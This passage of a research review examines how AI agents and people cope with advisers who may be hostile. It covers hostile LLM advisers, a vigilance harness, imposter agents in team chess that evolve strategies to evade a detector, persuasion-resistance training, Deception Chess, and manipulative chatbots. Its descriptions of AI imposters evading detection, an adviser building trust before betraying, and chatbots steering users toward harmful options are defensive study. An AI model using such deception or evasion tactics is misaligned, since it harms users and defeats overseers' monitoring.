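The model therefore explains how competition can make a self-interested adviser honest, but neither speaker is hostile. The quack wants to be picked and does not care what the judge then believes about the answer. He also knows too little to choose a lie well. A hostile oracle knows the right answer and could tell a lie close to it. If the truth is 0.60 and it says 0.61, a hint with e = 0.5 exposes the lie only 1% of the time, so the judge could do little better than choose between the two advisers at random. An error of 0.01 may be harmless in a temperature forecast, but in chess, moving a piece to a square next to the correct one can lose the game.

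## How well do language-model agents handle advisers of unknown intent?

An agent that shops or writes code for a user often has only one adviser, with nobody to argue the other side. Robinson and colleagues built three kinds of task to measure how such an adviser changes an agent's choices. In web navigation, the agent must follow links between sites to find a safe download of a video game demo, and some pages carry viruses. In online buying, it must pick the best of four listings for an item, one of which is a scam. In code merging, it must accept one of four proposed changes to a program, only one of which safely fixes a security flaw. There are four web navigation tasks and ten of each other kind.

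Robinson and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-5 as the adviser. It sees what the agent sees, and they also give it the right answer. Before each decision, it writes one or two sentences. A friendly adviser argues for the best option, and a hostile one argues against it or for a bad option. The agent learns only that another player recommends something. All six models tested as agents are newer than GPT-5, so the adviser's advantage comes from its information rather than greater skill.

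| Task | No adviser | Hostile adviser | Friendly adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 79.2% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Online buying | 67.8% | 21.7% | 91.7% |
| Code merging | 66.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% |
| Average | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

On average, hostile advice cut the success rate by 40.6 percentage points and friendly advice raised it by 19.9. In online buying, agents with a hostile adviser did slightly worse than random choice among the four listings. The figures for single models are rough because there are so few tasks. For example, Claude Opus 4.8's drop from 75% to zero in web navigation is a difference of three tasks. In code merging, its success rate fell only from 70% to 60%.

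Models that did well alone did not reliably do well under hostile advice. The correlation was 0.28 across 18 combinations of model and task, too few to rule out a moderate link.

Applying the earlier threshold rule to the averages in the table gives (71.2 − 30.6) / (91.1 − 30.6), or about 67%. Agents that react to advice as these did would do better with no adviser unless more than about two thirds of their advisers were friendly.

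### The models could judge the advice when asked

Robinson and colleagues next asked each model to rate the suggested action from −1, for one that works against the task, to 1, for an ideal one. The ratings averaged −0.47 for hostile suggestions and 0.54 for friendly ones, and every model rated the friendly ones higher. The researchers conclude that the agents can evaluate suggestions but fail because they trust too readily. They suspect that training on human approval, which can make models too agreeable, is partly responsible, though the experiment doesn't test this.

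Another possible reason is that the agents were told to reply with only their choice, so some may never have evaluated the suggestion. The ratings also had weaknesses. Good links in web navigation averaged only 0.05, perhaps because nearly every page on such sites looks dangerous, and Opus 4.8 rated hostile suggestions at only −0.17.

Robinson and colleagues tested whether a warning is enough by adding two sentences telling the agent that the recommendation might be helpful or manipulative, and to follow it only if the agent believed it was correct. The warning raised success under hostile advice by 18.1 points but lowered it under friendly advice by 15.6. In code merging, it made almost no difference under hostile advice.

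### The vigilance harness

Their stronger remedy is a "vigilance harness", a program that queries the model several times and combines the answers. It keeps the adviser's argument away from the queries that evaluate and choose:

1. One query reads the advice and extracts the action it recommends.
2. A second sees that action but not the argument for it, and estimates its value v between −1 and 1.
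3. A third sees neither, and names the action the agent would take by itself.

The harness also keeps a number λ between 0 and 1, its running estimate of how useful the adviser is, which starts at 0.5. It treats (1 + v) / 2 as the probability that a friendly adviser would make the suggestion, and (1 − v) / 2 as the probability that a hostile one would. Bayes' rule then gives

P = λ(1 + v) / [λ(1 + v) + (1 − λ)(1 − v)].

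The harness moves λ only part of the way to P:

new λ = λ + α × |v| × (P − λ).

Robinson and colleagues set the step size α to 0.5. After the update, the agent's own choice gets a score of τ, an estimate of how often the agent succeeds alone, and the adviser's choice gets a score of λ. If the two choices differ, the harness takes the action with the higher score.

Agents working alone succeeded 71.2% of the time. With the harness, they succeeded 66.9% of the time under hostile advice, 36.4 points more than without it, and 73.9% of the time under friendly advice, 17.2 points less than without it. The harness therefore removed most of the harm from hostile advice, but also most of the benefit from friendly advice.

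### Where the benefit of good advice goes

A single decision shows why. Suppose τ is 0.7, λ is still 0.5, and the adviser recommends something other than the agent's own choice. P is then (1 + v) / 2, and for a positive v the update gives

new λ = 0.5 + v² / 4.

This exceeds 0.7 only if v is above √0.8 (about 0.89). The harness would therefore reject a suggestion that the model rated at 0.8, even though the model never rated its own choice. A perfect rating of 1 raises λ only to 0.75, so an agent with a τ above 0.75 never follows a first suggestion that it disagrees with. If the harness chose before updating λ, λ would still be 0.5 and the harness would reject every first suggestion that the agent disagreed with.

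In online buying and code merging, each task consists of one decision, so if λ resets to 0.5 for each task, there is only one suggestion before it resets. Results with other values of τ suggest that λ does reset. When τ is 0.2, even the worst possible rating leaves λ at 0.25, so the harness should always obey. With this setting, agents in both tasks always succeeded with a friendly adviser and never with a hostile one.

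A τ of 0.5 is more useful, because the harness then follows any first suggestion with a positive rating. Averaging the two one-decision tasks gives these success rates:

| Policy | Hostile adviser | Friendly adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 67% | 67% |
| Advice without the harness | 31% | 95% |
| Harness, τ = success rate alone | 65% | 78% |
| Harness, τ = 0.5 | 57% | 97% |

With τ at 0.5, the harness beats unprotected advice whichever adviser the agent has. It also beats having no adviser if the prior probability that the adviser is friendly is above about 27%. The higher setting of τ is better only when that prior is below about 30%. The harness can represent this prior only through the fixed starting value of λ. Robinson and colleagues advise setting τ close to the agent's true ability, but the best setting also depends on how often the adviser is hostile.

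In web navigation, by contrast, agents with a friendly adviser and τ at 0.5 succeeded only 33% of the time, compared with 79% when they worked alone. Robinson and colleagues do not explain this. Low ratings for good links would have pulled λ down, and an agent that switches between its own route and the adviser's may waste its limited moves.

Over all three tasks, the harness with Robinson and colleagues' settings beats both ignoring advice and taking it without protection only when the prior is between about 61% and 68%, and then by less than half a point. Their result is good evidence that an agent can defend itself against an ordinary hostile adviser, but much weaker evidence that it can benefit from an adviser of unknown type.

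The harness also depends on how well the model can rate actions. In an additional test on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, the models rated harmful moves too favourably, and the simple warning protected better than the harness did. An oracle far more capable than the agent would make this problem worse. A friendly oracle could sometimes help by explaining what to check, such as the exact input that breaks a program. But the harness discards the explanation because it cannot separate a useful argument from a manipulative one.

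### Trust that outlasts the evidence

In a task with many decisions, λ carries over from one suggestion to the next, which helps with modest but consistent advice. If τ is 0.7 and every suggestion is rated 0.6, λ rises to 0.59, then 0.67, then 0.73, and the harness follows the third suggestion.

The same memory would help an adviser that behaves well in order to betray the agent later. Five suggestions rated 0.9 raise λ to about 0.97. If the sixth is rated −0.8, λ falls only to about 0.89, still above the threshold τ = 0.7. The harness would then follow a suggestion that the model rated very harmful, because the final choice compares λ with τ and does not use v again. A simple fix would be to reject any suggestion with a negative rating, whatever the adviser's record.

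Robinson and colleagues' experiments could not reveal this weakness because each adviser was either always helpful or always harmful. The hostile adviser also had no information about the harness and no chance to adapt to it.

### One imposter among four chess players

A hostile suggestion can also come from inside a team. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) studies this with GAMBIT, a chess test in which four copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro choose moves together. Before most moves, the chess program Stockfish supplies four candidates of different quality without indicating which is best. Each agent analyses one candidate in writing, reads the others' analyses, recommends a move and votes. The team plays against a weakened Stockfish, which is at about the level of a strong national player.

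In some games, one of the agents is an imposter that argues for a weak move. The researchers developed the imposters' strategies over several rounds, keeping those that did the most damage and escaped detection. "Early" imposters use strategies from the start of this process, and "strong" ones use strategies from the end.

Stockfish scores the final position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +100 means the team is ahead by the equivalent of one pawn. The table gives the median over 20 games for each condition.

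| What the honest agents have | No imposter | Early imposters | Strong imposters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | +198 | −116 | −284.5 |
| A warning | +46.5 | +72 | +145 |
| A detector's report | +93 | Not tested | +30.5 |
| A warning and a report | +33 | Not tested | +31.5 |
| A detector that silently expels suspects | Not tested | Not tested | +262 |

A single agent playing without a team scored 0, so four honest agents gained about two pawns by working together. One imposter more than reversed that gain. Replacing one agent with a weak but honest chess player did much less harm, and the team still scored +91. As with the car buyer advised by an ignorant friend or by the seller's mechanic, the other agents could correct random mistakes more easily than deliberate ones.

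An imposter also reverses the link between agreement and move quality. Without an imposter, the team's move was on average 19 centipawns worse than the best candidate after a unanimous vote and 35 worse after a divided one. With an imposter, it was 80 worse after a unanimous vote and 21 worse after a divided one, because a unanimous vote then meant that all three honest agents had accepted the imposter's move.

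### When is a warning worth its cost?

The warning told the agents that one of them might be an imposter. When there was no imposter, it lowered the median by about 150 centipawns. Honest agents accused one another, and some decided they must be the imposter. They also produced 57% more reasoning text. But the same warning raised the median by about 430 centipawns against the strong imposters and by 188 against the early ones.

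Le Mercier and colleagues recommend against warning the agents, but whether a warning pays depends on the prior. If an imposter is present with probability q, the warning is worth giving when

q > cost / (cost + gain).

With median scores, the break-even rate of imposters is 151.5 / (151.5 + 429.5), or about 26% of games, against the strong imposters and about 45% against the early ones. Mean scores, which suit this calculation better, give about 27% and 31%. A team should therefore leave the warning out if it expects an imposter in one game out of a hundred, and include it if it expects one in half its games.

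These thresholds are estimates. The warned and unwarned teams faced strong imposters under different rules for which move the imposter had to discuss, so some of the 430 centipawns may come from that difference. The 150-centipawn loss is also uncertain. Le Mercier and colleagues found a significant difference between warned and unwarned teams without an imposter, but their test combined the quality of play with the amount of reasoning before the vote. The amount of reasoning changed greatly, while the share of best moves hardly changed. The same test found no significant difference between the team with a weak honest member and the ordinary team, although their medians were 107 centipawns apart.

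Warned teams even did better against a strong imposter than with no imposter. Le Mercier and colleagues suggest that suspicion does less damage when there is a real imposter to suspect. Each condition had 20 games, so chance could also explain much of the gap.

The agents had little opportunity to learn whom to trust, because they could not see earlier turns and, in most conditions, the imposter was a different agent on each turn. They had to recognise a bad argument from a single discussion, which is harder than judging an adviser by its record. This setup also prevents an imposter from building up a reputation.

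### Telling the team or removing the suspect

The outside detector is a language model with three billion parameters, far smaller than the players. It reads the discussion without taking part and estimates the probability that each agent is the imposter. Le Mercier and colleagues trained it on early strategies and tested it against strong ones it had never seen. It flagged imposters using these strong strategies in 34% of their turns. In a separate test, Gemini itself judged complete discussions and missed 61% of imposters.

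Showing the team a report of the detector's estimates helped against a strong imposter but seemed to hurt when there was none. When the report cleared every teammate, some agents took it as proof that the others were good at chess. In the cases with no imposter, agents who had recommended the best move when the majority disagreed gave it up in 22 of 26 cases after seeing the report, compared with 8 of 26 when they did not see it.

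The report's wording may have contributed, because it included an instruction to prefer the move backed by teammates the detector trusted. If the detector trusts everyone, that means following the majority. Removing the instruction did not improve the score against strong imposters, but Le Mercier and colleagues did not test the shorter report in games without an imposter, where the instruction probably mattered most.

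The best results came from a detector that removed an agent for the rest of the game once it estimated a probability above 50% that the agent was the imposter, and told the other agents nothing. The median score rose to +262, slightly above that of an ordinary honest team. The paper reports that the detector expelled the imposter in 89% of games, after seven decisions on average, though the percentage cannot be exact because 89% of 20 games is 17.8.

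Part of this advantage comes from the set-up. Under silent expulsion, the imposter was the same agent for the whole game, so one detection was enough, while in the basic conditions a new imposter could appear on the next turn. A fairer comparison is a test in which the imposter also stayed the same and the team saw the detector's highest estimate so far. That team scored +46.5, so removing the suspect still seems much better than reporting it.

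Le Mercier and colleagues inferred, but did not test, that silent expulsion avoids the harm a warning does in games without an imposter. Their evidence is that the detector raised only one false flag in 796 team decisions without an imposter. At that rate, it would wrongly expel an agent in about one 20-move game out of 40. This would do far less harm than the warning, unless losing an honest agent were catastrophic. But the honest agents in those decisions were all copies of Gemini. They did not run the detector on the team with a weak honest member, which it might have wrongly flagged as an imposter.

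Silent expulsion also relies on the imposter misbehaving often. If the detector has a 34% chance of catching it on each turn, and the turns are independent, the chance of catching it within seven turns is 1 − 0.66⁷, or nearly 95%. A hostile adviser that saved its bad advice for one decisive move would give the detector only one chance, and would escape about two-thirds of the time.

Detectors also become outdated. One that looked for pairs of words had an F1 score of 0.99 on early strategies and 0.02 on later ones that had evolved to evade it. The main detector scored 0.62 on the later strategies. Updating it on 20 labelled examples of a particular strategy raised its score by 0.19 on average, with gains on 43 of 62 strategies. These updates require labels from someone who already knows which agent was the imposter, and a player with an oracle of unknown type has no such labels.

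### Training a model to change its mind at the right time

Another approach is to train the agent itself to handle persuasion, rather than rely on a harness or an outside detector. A model trained only to resist persuasion could become stubborn, so in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models to accept persuasion as well as resist it.

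They had two small language models discuss trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies, for instance one that gave in and one that stood firm, and the discussion continued separately from each. This produced a tree of possible conversations of up to four turns. The score of a reply y was

s(y) = correct(y) + the sum of s over the replies that directly follow y,

where correct(y) is 1 if the reply contains the right answer and 0 if not. Suppose one reply keeps the right answer and leads to two more right replies, while its alternative gives in and leads to one. They score 3 and 1, so the training teaches the model to prefer the first. In other conversations giving in scores higher, because the other speaker is right. Standing firm was the better reply more often, so the researchers dropped some of those examples to balance the two kinds.

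They then tested the models on discussions in which half of the suggestions would correct a wrong answer and half would spoil a right one. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model:

| Training | Right after bad persuasion | Right after good persuasion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
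| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Balanced training did best in both columns. Training only to resist destroyed the model's ability to accept corrections and did not make it better at resisting on this test. Its results varied widely from run to run, and in some runs of a related test the model refused to answer. On a separate test of deliberate misinformation, balanced training reduced the share of false claims the model adopted from 61% to 23%, and training only to resist reduced it to 15%.

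The untrained model's accuracy fell from 73% to 40% when it was asked "Are you sure?", while the balanced model's stayed at 73%. When the untrained 70B model discussed questions with a smaller model, the team's accuracy depended heavily on which model spoke first. Balanced training removed most of that dependence, though it raised the team's average accuracy only from 71.7% to 74.2%.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then examined what made a balanced model switch answers. In a smaller trained model, the probabilities the model assigned to its own answer and to the alternative predicted its decision 96% of the time. The other speaker's apparent confidence had no significant effect. The training had taught the model to compare the answers and adopt the more plausible one.

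This works for trivia because the more plausible answer is usually the right one. A hostile adviser would look for false answers that the model finds plausible, and the training doesn't teach the model to account for the adviser's reasons for choosing an answer. The method also needs questions with known answers. The mix of good and bad suggestions in the training examples acts much like a prior, since a model trained on one kind of persuasion treats all persuasion as that kind. Equal numbers of each suit advisers who are right about half the time, but might make the model too likely to accept suggestions from an adviser that is probably hostile.

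Later work has looked more at the source of the suggestion. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) varies how much reason a model has to trust its peers, how the peers behave, and how confident the model is in its own answer. Current models still struggled both to resist misinformation and to use their peers' help to correct mistakes. Of the training methods the paper compares, reinforcement learning with a simple outcome reward gave the best absolute performance but reduced the models' relative robustness. A model can therefore score higher on such a test by answering better in general, without getting better at judging when to listen to its peers.

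*Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) directly trains a model to judge which peer to trust. Before answering, the model has to name its most reliable peer, which it should be able to work out from the peers' behaviour in earlier rounds. Rewarding only the final answer gives the model little information about whether it trusted the right peer, so the paper adds a reward of 1 for naming the right peer and 0 for any other.

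As a side effect, the extra reward led models to identify the reliable peer from accidental clues in the current round and to stop reasoning from the peers' records. A hostile adviser could remove those clues, just as a sneaky prover could drop the style that identified it.

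## How well do people handle advisers who may be lying?

A person whose advisers may be lying can try to judge the advice, the advisers, or both. Two trial games of Deception Chess illustrate that success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

Yudkowsky suggested on Facebook that a chess game with some dishonest advisers could indicate whether people can get AI systems to do alignment research for them without knowing if the systems are honest. In October 2023 Zane, a member of the online forum LessWrong, took this up in *Lying to chess players for alignment*. In Zane's design, a player faces a stronger opponent and gets advice from three people who play better than the opponent. One adviser is honest, while the other two secretly want the player to lose. All three explain their suggestions and can argue with one another, but they may not use chess programs.

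*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game, which lasted about two and a half hours. Alex played against a computer, with Zane as the honest adviser and Aphyer and Adam as the liars. Zane roughly estimated Alex's rating at 800 to 900, the computer's at 1200 to 1300 and the advisers' at 1500 to 1600. By the standard rating formula, someone at Alex's level would score about 9% against such a computer, and someone at the advisers' level about 85%.

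Alex won, but he was 70% confident that Aphyer was the honest adviser. With no information, he would have given each adviser a one in three chance, so the discussion had made him much more confident in the wrong adviser.

Alex's mistake did little harm because he had concentrated on judging moves. He compared each suggestion with the alternatives, which he found much easier than thinking of good moves himself. He also treated agreement among all three advisers as strong evidence for a move. This makes sense when one adviser is known to be honest, because the honest adviser must also support the move, though that adviser can still be wrong. When the advisers disagreed, Alex avoided positions that looked risky, even if most advisers recommended them.

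### Why the liars failed

Aphyer planned to be almost entirely honest at first and betray Alex later. The first part worked. Aphyer once mentioned an alternative to a move that Adam and Zane both recommended, and Alex played the alternative without telling anyone. But the computer played much worse than Aphyer had expected, giving away pawns and making a string of simple mistakes after move 25, and Alex won before Aphyer could betray him. Aphyer thinks another 15 moves would quite likely have been enough to sabotage Alex.

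Adam was more aggressive. At move 17 he suggested a pawn move that turned out to be Alex's first big mistake, and nobody objected much. Later he kept recommending a king move that everyone else thought was bad.

Aphyer also saved Alex from a blunder by accident. At move 21, Zane and Adam wanted to put the queen in the centre. Aphyer privately agreed that this was the best move, so Aphyer invented a warning that the queen could get trapped and said the suggestion was probably Zane's plot. Alex chose a quieter queen move. A chess program later showed that the danger was real and that the quieter move was better. A liar has to know which move is best to steer a player away from it, and a hostile oracle would rarely get this wrong.

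### The second game

The next player, Max, was new to chess. His opponent was a slightly weaker computer, and his advisers had ratings of about 1900 on Chess.com, where ratings tend to be higher than in club play. Conor was honest, and Blake and Henri were the liars.

Max had trouble with chess notation. He seems to have misunderstood his advisers on the second move, and at move 15 he moved the wrong pawn. He was also short of time. At move 22, Blake told him to capture a rook with his knight. Conor insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but Max captured the rook immediately. The computer took his queen and checkmated him 12 moves later.

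Max said afterwards that he had been sure Blake was lying. He had not realised there were two liars, but when Zane told him, he correctly picked Henri as the second, with 90% confidence. Max still lost. He judged his advisers better than Alex did, though the blunder may have helped convince him that Blake was lying.

The wider gap in skill also made honest advice harder to defend. The advisers could not usefully discuss more than a move or two ahead with Max, so they argued from general principles. Conor found it harder to justify his suggestions this way, because a liar can find a general principle to support almost any move.

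### What one win and one loss can tell us

If Alex had picked an adviser at random and obeyed that person all game, he would have won about 28% of the time, assuming he always lost with a liar and won 85% of games with Zane. A player who always recognised the honest adviser would win 85%. Alex's win is therefore only weak evidence that he could tell who was honest, since a perfect judge of advisers would be only about three times as likely to win as someone who picked one at random. The computer's poor play weakens that evidence further.

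One win in two games is statistically compatible with any underlying win rate from about 1% to 99%. Neither Alex nor Max played any games alone or with three honest advisers. Readers argued about whether Max's trouble with notation spoiled the test. Some said a novice who misreads notation would lose even with honest advisers. Others replied that people who consult far more capable systems will be confused too, and that a good adviser has to deal with this. Games with three honest advisers would have shown how much of the loss came from the lies.

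Zane never organised a third game. A faster test would use single positions instead of whole games, since each position gives a separate result. *AI debate* (Willis, 2023) contains two such positions for readers to try, with arguments written for two imaginary AI advisers.

### Should an honest adviser hide a good move?

Late in the first game, Zane recommended a sacrifice that would have led to a simpler endgame, which Zane thought was winning. The others were suspicious, and Alex played something else. Zane later wondered whether it would have been better not to suggest moves that look like sabotage, even when they seem right.

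An honest adviser can sometimes help more by recommending a weaker move that the player is more likely to accept. Suppose Alex wins 60% of the time if he ignores the advice. A brilliant move would win 95% of the time, but it looks suspicious, so he would accept it only one time in five. A plainer move would win 85% of the time, and he would accept it four times in five. His overall chance of winning is then 67% if the adviser suggests the brilliant move and 80% if the adviser suggests the plainer one. A rejected suggestion might also reduce Alex's trust in the adviser, which would further favor the plainer move.

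Morris described this pressure in his model of an adviser who fears looking biased. An honest adviser who gives in to it chooses moves partly for how they look, as a liar does, so the player loses a way to tell the two apart. Zane considered the approach very risky and doubted that it would have worked. The adviser may also be wrong about a move, as Zane was about the queen move. The adviser avoids this dilemma only when they can prove that the move works.

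### An adviser who lies only when ignored

Alex's misplaced trust in Aphyer was one person's error in one game. Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021) tested on a larger scale whether a dishonest adviser can win more influence than an honest one, in *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*.

In their game, a client chooses one of two advisers in each round, and that adviser bets for her on black or white. Both advisers see the same evidence about which colour will win. The client sees both recommendations and the result, but not the evidence. The advisers care only about being chosen.

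The theory assumes that the client gives the advisers weights w₁ and w₂, which add up to 1, and chooses the adviser with the larger weight. If c₁ and c₂ are the probabilities that they gave to the colour that won, the first adviser's new weight is

w₁c₁² / (w₁c₁² + w₂c₂²).

Suppose the chosen adviser has a weight of 0.8 and the ignored one 0.2, and black has a 40% chance of winning. The chosen adviser cautiously gives black a probability of 4/9. If the ignored adviser says the same, the weights do not change. If it claims to be certain of white and white wins, its weight rises only to about 0.45, because the chosen adviser also favoured white. If it claims to be certain of black and black wins, its weight rises to about 0.56 and the client switches to it. An adviser can therefore gain by contradicting the evidence when it is being ignored, but does best to stay close to the evidence once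 chosen.

The researchers then programmed two advisers and let people choose between them for 20 rounds. One adviser was always honest. The strategic one was honest when chosen, but when it was ignored and the evidence was weak, it recommended the less likely colour. After a pilot with 28 people, six preregistered experiments tested 802 more. The table shows results for the weakest evidence. The effect is the rise per round in the log-odds of choosing the strategic adviser, and the last column shows what this would mean for a client who began with a 50% chance of choosing it.

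| Who chose | Sample | Effect per round | Chance of choosing the strategic adviser in round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, paid for wins | 40 | 0.10 | 87% |
| Individuals, flat payment | 35 | 0.04 | 68% |
| Individuals, paid for wins (repeat) | 45 | 0.01 | 55% |
| Groups of five in a laboratory, by majority vote | 30 groups | 0.06 | 76% |
| Pairs who discussed the choice | 50 pairs | 0.05 | 72% |

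Only the repeat with 45 people did not show a statistically clear effect. It used much the same set-up as the experiment in the first row, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Two further samples, of 60 and 50 individuals, gave effects of 0.09 and 0.10.

People were most likely to switch advisers when they had just lost and the adviser they had ignored had recommended the other colour. The strategic adviser's lies made this situation more common. This does not mean lies are generally more persuasive. Setionago (2026), in *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation*, reports on four experiments in which truthful messages persuaded people better than false ones.

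The clients' choice of adviser also made no difference to their average earnings, because the strategic adviser became honest as soon as they chose it. In most rounds with the weakest evidence, each colour had an even chance of winning, so dishonest advice was right as often as honest advice. These experiments therefore show how a dishonest adviser can gain influence, but not whether people would keep following one that used its influence to harm them.

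People playing the adviser seem to use a milder form of this strategy. In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, Hertz and colleagues (2017) found that participants exaggerated their confidence more when the client was ignoring them. Kurvers and colleagues note that such participants tended to overstate the evidence rather than contradict it.

### An adviser who waits for the important round

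Ettinger and Jehiel studied a repeated game in which the adviser, or sender, could do harm. The game had 20 rounds, and the fifth was the most important. The hostile senders were people, and the friendly ones were machines that always told the truth. After each round, the receiver learned whether the sender had lied. About a quarter of the hostile senders saved their lie for the fifth round.

Ettinger and Jehiel can explain the results by assuming that three quarters of the participants reason coarsely. A coarse receiver, for example, might know roughly how often hostile senders lie but not consider when they lie. In the basic version, one sender in five was friendly. A receiver who thinks that hostile senders lie half the time in every round will be 80% sure that a sender is friendly after four true messages. If a quarter of hostile senders always tell the truth until round five and the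 rest lie half the time, the correct probability is about 46%.

### AI advisers with hidden aims

Aphyer suggested after the chess game that people may be specialised for this kind of deception and that AI systems might master it late. Two experiments with chatbots give reason to doubt that this protects people much.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 233 people to discuss hypothetical decisions about money or emotional problems with one of three AI agents. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated the options before and after the conversation. A neutral agent tried to help them. A manipulative agent had a hidden aim to steer them toward a harmful option, and a third agent had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics.

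| Decisions and agent | Switched to a harmful option | Switched to the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| Financial, manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| Financial, manipulative with tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% |
| Emotional, neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Emotional, manipulative | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Emotional, manipulative with tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The list of tactics made almost no difference to these rates, so a hidden aim alone was enough to produce them. Most people also found the manipulative agents helpful. In the financial scenarios, 13% of people with the plain manipulative agent and 29% of those with the tactical one mentioned signs of a hidden motive. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 8% and 10%. The researchers did not ask about hidden motives directly, so more people may have been suspicious.

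We can roughly apply the earlier threshold rule by counting a switch to the best option as a gain of 1 and a switch to a harmful one as a loss of 1, and assuming that people without an agent would not have switched. People who react like this to a plain manipulative agent would then benefit from an agent of unknown type only if the probability that it was neutral was above about 67% in the emotional scenarios and 94% in the financial ones. The financial figure is especially uncertain because the paper's abstract gives the share of people with the neutral agent who switched to a harmful option as 35.8%, not 28.3%. If 35.8% is correct, even the neutral agent did slightly more harm than good.

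Smith, Eslami and colleagues tested whether exposing the manipulation helps in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026). All 488 participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money toward risky choices. After the third reply, 238 of them saw a warning. The interface then labelled manipulative replies for this group, who could open an explanation of the tactic and the motive.

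On a scale from 0 to 100, people without the warnings moved 15.3 points toward the belief the chatbot was promoting, while people with the warnings moved 3.3 points. After adjusting for topic, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 8 to 16 points, so the effect is fairly well established. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their beliefs.

The warnings rarely led people to confront the chatbot. People offered no resistance in 40.5% of their messages, argued with the content in 28.4%, and challenged the chatbot's motives in 4.6%. Like Alex, they mostly judged the advice rather than the adviser. Those who resisted less often also tended to change their beliefs more, but this correlation does not show that arguing protected anyone.

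The labels were more reliable than a real system's would be, because they came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies, they agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. The experiment also had no friendly chatbot, so it cannot show how much good advice people would reject after a false warning. Rejecting good advice was the main drawback of warning language-model agents. The experiment also does not separate the effect of the detailed labels from the effect of simply saying that the chatbot could be manipulative.

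### What the experiments vary

| Experiment | Adviser's advantage | Advisers | What people learned before the next decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zane | Greater skill at chess | Three, one honest | The opponent's reply |
| Kurvers and colleagues | Private evidence | Two, one always honest | The winning colour |
| Ettinger and Jehiel | Private knowledge of the truth | One, friendly or hostile | Whether the adviser had lied |
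| Sabour and colleagues | A chatbot's knowledge and fluency | One, neutral or manipulative | Nothing about the outcome |
| Smith and colleagues | A chatbot's knowledge and fluency | One, manipulative | Nothing, or labels on manipulative replies |

Prompt feedback did not protect people in the two experiments that gave the most of it. A dishonest adviser had a clean record until the first lie, and one who lied only when the odds were nearly even had a record as good as an honest adviser's. Alex had less feedback but, unlike the clients in the betting game, could examine the position himself.

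Knowing about the deception probably helped. Alex says he played safe because he knew some of his advisers were lying, and warnings greatly reduced the chatbot's influence in the experiment by Smith and colleagues. But Max also knew some of his advisers were lying, and he still followed a liar under time pressure. His game suggests that a warning is of limited use to someone without the skill or time to check the advice.

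None of these experiments combined an adviser of unknown type with a very large gap in skill. People who judged debates or checked written solutions also faced more capable or better-informed advisers, but the rules made the arguments easier to compare or check. Zane suspected that Alex's success might disappear if a novice were advised by Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. Max's game is weak evidence for this, though its advisers were far below Carlsen's level.

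## Could this training produce strategies that people did not design?

Miller and colleagues hope that self-play would give the learner and both oracles "strategies far better than what humans could directly devise". This would mean better chess moves, better ways for the oracles to advise or deceive, and better ways for the learner to use advice it cannot trust. There is strong evidence that programs can find better moves. Programs have also found new ways to deceive, though the clearest case involves an opponent rather than an adviser. There is almost no direct evidence about the learner, whose strategy matters most for the oracle approach.

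The designers of a game can miss even a simple strategy. In the earlier game with two prizes and a trap, the friendly oracle can prove that it is friendly by naming the trap first. Miller and colleagues seem to have missed this, although they invented the game.

### Chess ideas that nobody programmed

Older chess programs judged positions by criteria that people had written, such as counting a knight as worth three pawns. AlphaZero developed its own criteria by playing against itself. Miller and colleagues write that its mix of aggression and patience awed the chess world. They also report anecdotally that top players now seem more willing to advance the h-pawn, which starts at the edge of the board.

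A program can play better just by calculating further, without new ideas. Many of AlphaZero's ideas are familiar. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the activity inside its network, although AlphaZero was trained without human games. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a more mixed pattern in another network of grandmaster strength. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers.

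Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for ideas that AlphaZero has and people lack. The network turns each position into a long list of numbers, z. For a given starting position, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line it had considered. They then looked for a list of weights v such that

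v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from the worse one. Many such lists exist, so they took the one with the smallest total of absolute weights, which sets most weights to zero. The result is a candidate concept, something that the preferred plan increases. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

Two filters removed most of the candidates. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the finished version in positions where the concept applied, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the concepts that survived, a short course of examples improved the early version as much as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play would have. The second filter kept a concept only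 if the researchers could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games. It removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

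| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
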